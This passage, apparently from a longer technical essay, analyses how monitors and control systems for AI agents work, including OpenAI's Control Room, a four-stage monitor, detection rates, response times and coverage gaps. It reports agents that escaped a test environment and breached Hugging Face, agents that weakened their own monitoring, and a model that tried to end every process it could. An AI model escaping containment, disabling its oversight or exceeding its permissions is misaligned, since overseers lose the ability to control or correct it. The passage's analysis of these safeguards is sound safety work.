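Defining a safe state is difficult too. A robot holding a pan of hot oil is still dangerous if it freezes. It needs a clear, heatproof surface within reach, and the nearest one may change with each step of the task. Designers could apply the coverage rule from ASTM F3269 to each step, so that the robot may lift the pan only if it has somewhere safe to put it down. But they can't list every step in advance if people can give the robot any instruction.

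### Writing rules for a software agent

A language model by itself only produces text. When it works as an agent, a surrounding program looks for requests in that text, such as reading a file or sending an email, and carries them out. The program returns the result to the model, which writes its next request. A monitor between the model and the tools can hold a request for as long as necessary, whereas a vehicle approaching a parked van keeps moving while its monitor runs its checks.

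AgentSpec, a language for writing limits on such agents, divides each rule into a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. Suppose the company that runs the delivery vehicle also uses an agent to rearrange deliveries and inform customers. One of its rules might be:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent requests to send a message |
| Condition | The message would go to more than 50 people, or bring the day's total above 500 |
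| Enforcement | Hold the message until an employee approves it |

If the agent then tries to announce a delay, the rule works like this:

1. The model writes a request to tell 2,000 customers that their parcels will be late.
2. The surrounding program passes the request to the monitor before acting on it.
3. The request matches the trigger, so the monitor counts the recipients and adds them to the day's total.
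4. Both numbers exceed their limits, so the monitor holds the message and alerts an employee.
5. The employee approves or rejects the message, and the program reports the decision to the model.

The monitor does not have to interpret the model's reasoning, and engineers can test the rule thoroughly or even write it in temporal logic. But the rule covers only what its author thought of, so it would not stop the agent from wrongly telling forty customers that their parcels were lost.

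OpenAI uses a rule with this structure to stop research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the system, Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November 2026. When one of OpenAI's monitoring systems determines that a job should stop, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which records the job as terminated. The trigger is a job's request for output from a model, the condition is that Control Room no longer lists the job as authorized, and the enforcement is to refuse the request.

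OpenAI put this check in the software that runs the models because that software is more uniform and has fewer paths to protect than the code of individual jobs, which researchers keep changing. Doer/checker designs keep the doer and the checker separate for a similar reason.

Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to stop a model's output, because the system stores recent authorizations to handle the number of requests. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. Even an immediate refusal would not recall an email the agent had already sent or, by itself, end a program it had already started.

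### A language model as the judge

Control Room can stop a job, but other systems have to decide when it should. Simple conditions are often not enough, because deleting a file may be what the user asked for or a serious mistake. OpenAI therefore uses language models as judges.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes why the company built a monitor that examines a model's whole sequence of actions. OpenAI had given some employees access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods, but suspended access after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. Some of the individual steps looked acceptable, although the sequence led to a result that nobody would have approved. The new monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

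To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were all low severity. It does not give the number of situations or the rates of misses and false alarms. The model also did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the before-and-after comparison is less exact.

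The severity ratings also call for some caution. In one case that the safeguards missed, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine. The command timed out and had no effect. Even if it had worked, the problem might have been minor on a research computer, but the FAA classifies aircraft failures by their worst effect, so a manufacturer could not count on a command happening to time out.

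In October 2026, OpenAI described a larger monitoring system with four stages. The table combines the accounts in Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

| Stage | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Simple classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity |
| 1 | A language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools |
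| 2 | An investigating agent reconstructs the case from the full history and can run code in an isolated environment |
| 3 | For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the history with network records and other data before deciding whether to alert a person |

OpenAI set the stage 0 classifiers to catch as many violations as possible, even if this causes false alarms. Suppose a million sessions include 100 real violations. A classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other sessions would raise about 10,000 alarms, more than 99 per cent of them false. The later stages have to separate the real violations from the false alarms.

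Each stage can also dismiss a real violation. If each of the four stages recognizes 95 per cent of the violations that reach it, only about 81 per cent of violations lead to an alert (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Adding another such stage reduces false alarms but cannot raise coverage, whereas adding a second, separate protection can.

OpenAI sends a random 5 per cent of the activity that stage 0 does not flag to stage 1, to find out what stage 0 misses. This is a useful self-test, but it reveals rare misses slowly. About 59 violations would have to get past stage 0 before the sample had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and stage 1 would then have to recognize it.

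OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A distance check on a vehicle needs almost no computing power by comparison.

### Weaknesses that the judge and the agent share

According to Diario TI, the reviewer at stage 1 has the same context the agent had when it acted. This helps the reviewer understand why the agent did something, but it can also lead both to make the same mistake. Suppose a file wrongly describes the delivery company's live customer database as a test copy. The agent deletes some records, and the reviewer, relying on the same file, finds nothing wrong. If the two models learned from similar data, they may also share blind spots that don't come from the shared context.

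The network records at stage 3 are more like a vehicle's separate laser scanner, because they show what the computers did regardless of how the agent described it. But they cannot show whether the user wanted it done.

A judge that relies on the agent's written reasoning has another problem, because the monitored model produces that evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines a model's *monitorability* as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. If a new version of the model explained its actions less fully, the monitor would lose coverage without any change to its own software, much as a vehicle's monitor does when the brakes wear out.

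OpenAI says it measures monitorability during training and before deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes guidelines the company published in September 2026. Under one of them, the automated graders that reward a model during training should not see its reasoning. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks might learn to write reasoning that is less useful to a monitor.

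By the end of the year, OpenAI's leaders had proposed limits on how capable AI systems may become, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Before exceeding the first limit, a developer would have to meet criteria that focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI links the proposal to its finding that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable.

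### How much time a monitor has

A vehicle's monitor has to intervene while the vehicle still has room to stop. The equivalent for a software agent is the time between the first sign of trouble and irreversible harm. OpenAI has published targets or limits for most of the steps in between.

| Step | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Wait for the next check | 30 minutes (a target for some kinds of work) |
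| Alert the responsible teams | 30 minutes (a target) |
| Determine whether the alert is false | 30 minutes, after which the teams are expected to pause the activity |
| Stop the model's output | 35 seconds |

If every step took the full time, stopping an agent would take about an hour and a half. An agent that made one request every ten seconds could make more than 500 in that time. These figures come from announcements made between August and November, so they do not describe a single tested system. The actual response can be much faster. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026 the monitoring system took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet during training, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

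Whether an hour and a half is fast enough depends on the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards replayed the recorded activity with its newer monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. Even the slowest response in the table would have left more than a day before the breach.

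Diario TI points out that OpenAI did this reconstruction itself and that no independent validation has been published. OpenAI also improved its monitoring after the incident, so a replay of that incident is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar one.

Other harms don't allow that much time. An agent can delete a database or send 2,000 wrong messages in seconds, and developers could only learn what had happened from a review at the end of its turn. For actions like these, they need a rule that holds the request until a person or another system approves it. A slower judge is more useful for harm that builds up over many steps.

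The September guidelines would shorten response times during training by automatically pausing an affected run as well as alerting a person. This could save up to half an hour, but any sufficiently serious false alarm would also pause the run.

### Work that no monitor covered

The Hugging Face incident began during internal cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour were not active. OpenAI had not put those monitors in place there, so this was a gap in monitoring rather than a partial loss. A heartbeat can show that a monitor has stopped, but not that nobody installed one. To find such gaps, developers need to list all the work their models do and check each item for a monitor, as designers do with operating points under F3269.

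Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest, which were internal deployments and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful actions) of its most capable models. Other work with tools could go unmonitored. In August, the company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools of models at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, a more capable model, it required monitoring of all tool use.

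By November, OpenAI reported that it monitored its most advanced models in all internal deployments with tools and in "most" internal and external settings overall, which leaves some settings without a monitor.

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, estimated the earlier gap after examining OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company in the summer of 2026. Counting only models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, they estimated that about 75 to 94 per cent of the agents' internal traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the review assessed the system as it was on 21 July or earlier, and that OpenAI was already expanding it.

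If dangerous actions were spread evenly over this traffic, which they may not be, even a perfect monitor would have missed 6 to 25 per cent of them. It could have reduced the risk by a factor of only 4 to 17, while the delivery vehicle's monitor has to reduce risk by a factor of 1,000.

### What happens when the monitor is down

When a monitor fails, an agent could stop, continue without it or queue its requests until the monitor returns.

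| Response | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The agent takes no unmonitored actions | Work may be left half done, with some customer records in the old database and some in the new one |
| Continue | The work gets finished | Nothing detects or blocks a dangerous request |
| Queue | Requests wait until the monitor can check them | They may be out of date by then, and the model often needs the result of one request before it can write the next |

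Software agents are easier to pause safely than vehicles, because a paused agent cannot roll into a junction and a delayed email is usually only a nuisance. But if an agent is paused after cancelling a customer's old delivery and before booking the new one, the parcel will not arrive. Developers can avoid many such problems by grouping related changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, which databases have long made possible. Actions outside the database, such as a phone call to a driver, are harder to undo.

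OpenAI has published how one part of its system handles an outage of Control Room. The software refuses all requests for model output from the research jobs connected to Control Room. Engineers call this design *fail-closed*. It stops every connected job during an outage, including harmless ones, and OpenAI designed Control Room to keep running when other systems fail.

This rule covers the loss of the system that stops jobs. Raj describes no equivalent rule for the monitors that send Control Room requests to stop particular jobs. If those monitors failed silently, Control Room would receive no requests and, unless it had some other check, would keep authorizing jobs. FirstEnergy's operators had the same problem in 2003, when their alarm was quiet because it had stopped working. OpenAI could address this by making each job's authorization expire unless a working monitor keeps renewing it.

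Partial losses of monitoring have already occurred. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened existing monitoring during two internal coding tasks. Neither run stopped automatically, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). OpenAI now plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work and to automatically end any work that falls short. This would provide the missing response to a failed monitor only if OpenAI checks continuously, rather than just at the start of a job.

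### Taking safety credit for a monitor of agents

OpenAI says it relies more heavily on monitoring and isolated environments during training, when it is less certain that a model will behave as intended. It therefore counts on the monitor to reduce risk, so losing the monitor increases the risk even when no agent misbehaves.

The company uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still help. This works best if the layers fail independently, but a more capable model may be both better at finding weaknesses in its isolated environment and harder to monitor. Growing capability can then be a common cause that weakens both isolation and monitoring.

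*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that developers of the most advanced AI systems should base their safety cases on methods from established safety engineering. In its September guidelines, OpenAI calls such safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

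One obstacle is the demand rate. Suppose each request by an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous. A session with 100 requests then has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing at least one dangerous request, but a session with 20,000 has an 18 per cent chance. The rate may also rise during a session. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long periods of work, although additional training helped.

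In one respect, measuring the rate should be easier for software than for vehicles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 request in 100,000 is dangerous, developers would need about 300,000 requests without a dangerous one, and a busy company might collect that many in a day. But somebody has to recognize every dangerous request, and a count based on the monitor's alerts leaves out the ones it missed. The measured rate also applies only to that model and that kind of work. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, while the long-running model often kept trying, so a demand rate measured on the old models would have been too low for the new one. Terrosi and colleagues found a similar problem with coverage when they retrained their driving network.

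The limits are also less stable. A vehicle's minimum distance stays the same until engineers change it, but what an agent may do depends on instructions that a user can change mid-task. The developer can also change the judge's threshold. OpenAI says it has kept adjusting its monitor for long-running models to reduce unnecessary interruptions "without weakening the safeguards". To support that claim in a safety case, OpenAI would have to repeat the tests for missed violations after each adjustment, just as a car maker would have to recalculate the trigger distance after fitting different brakes.
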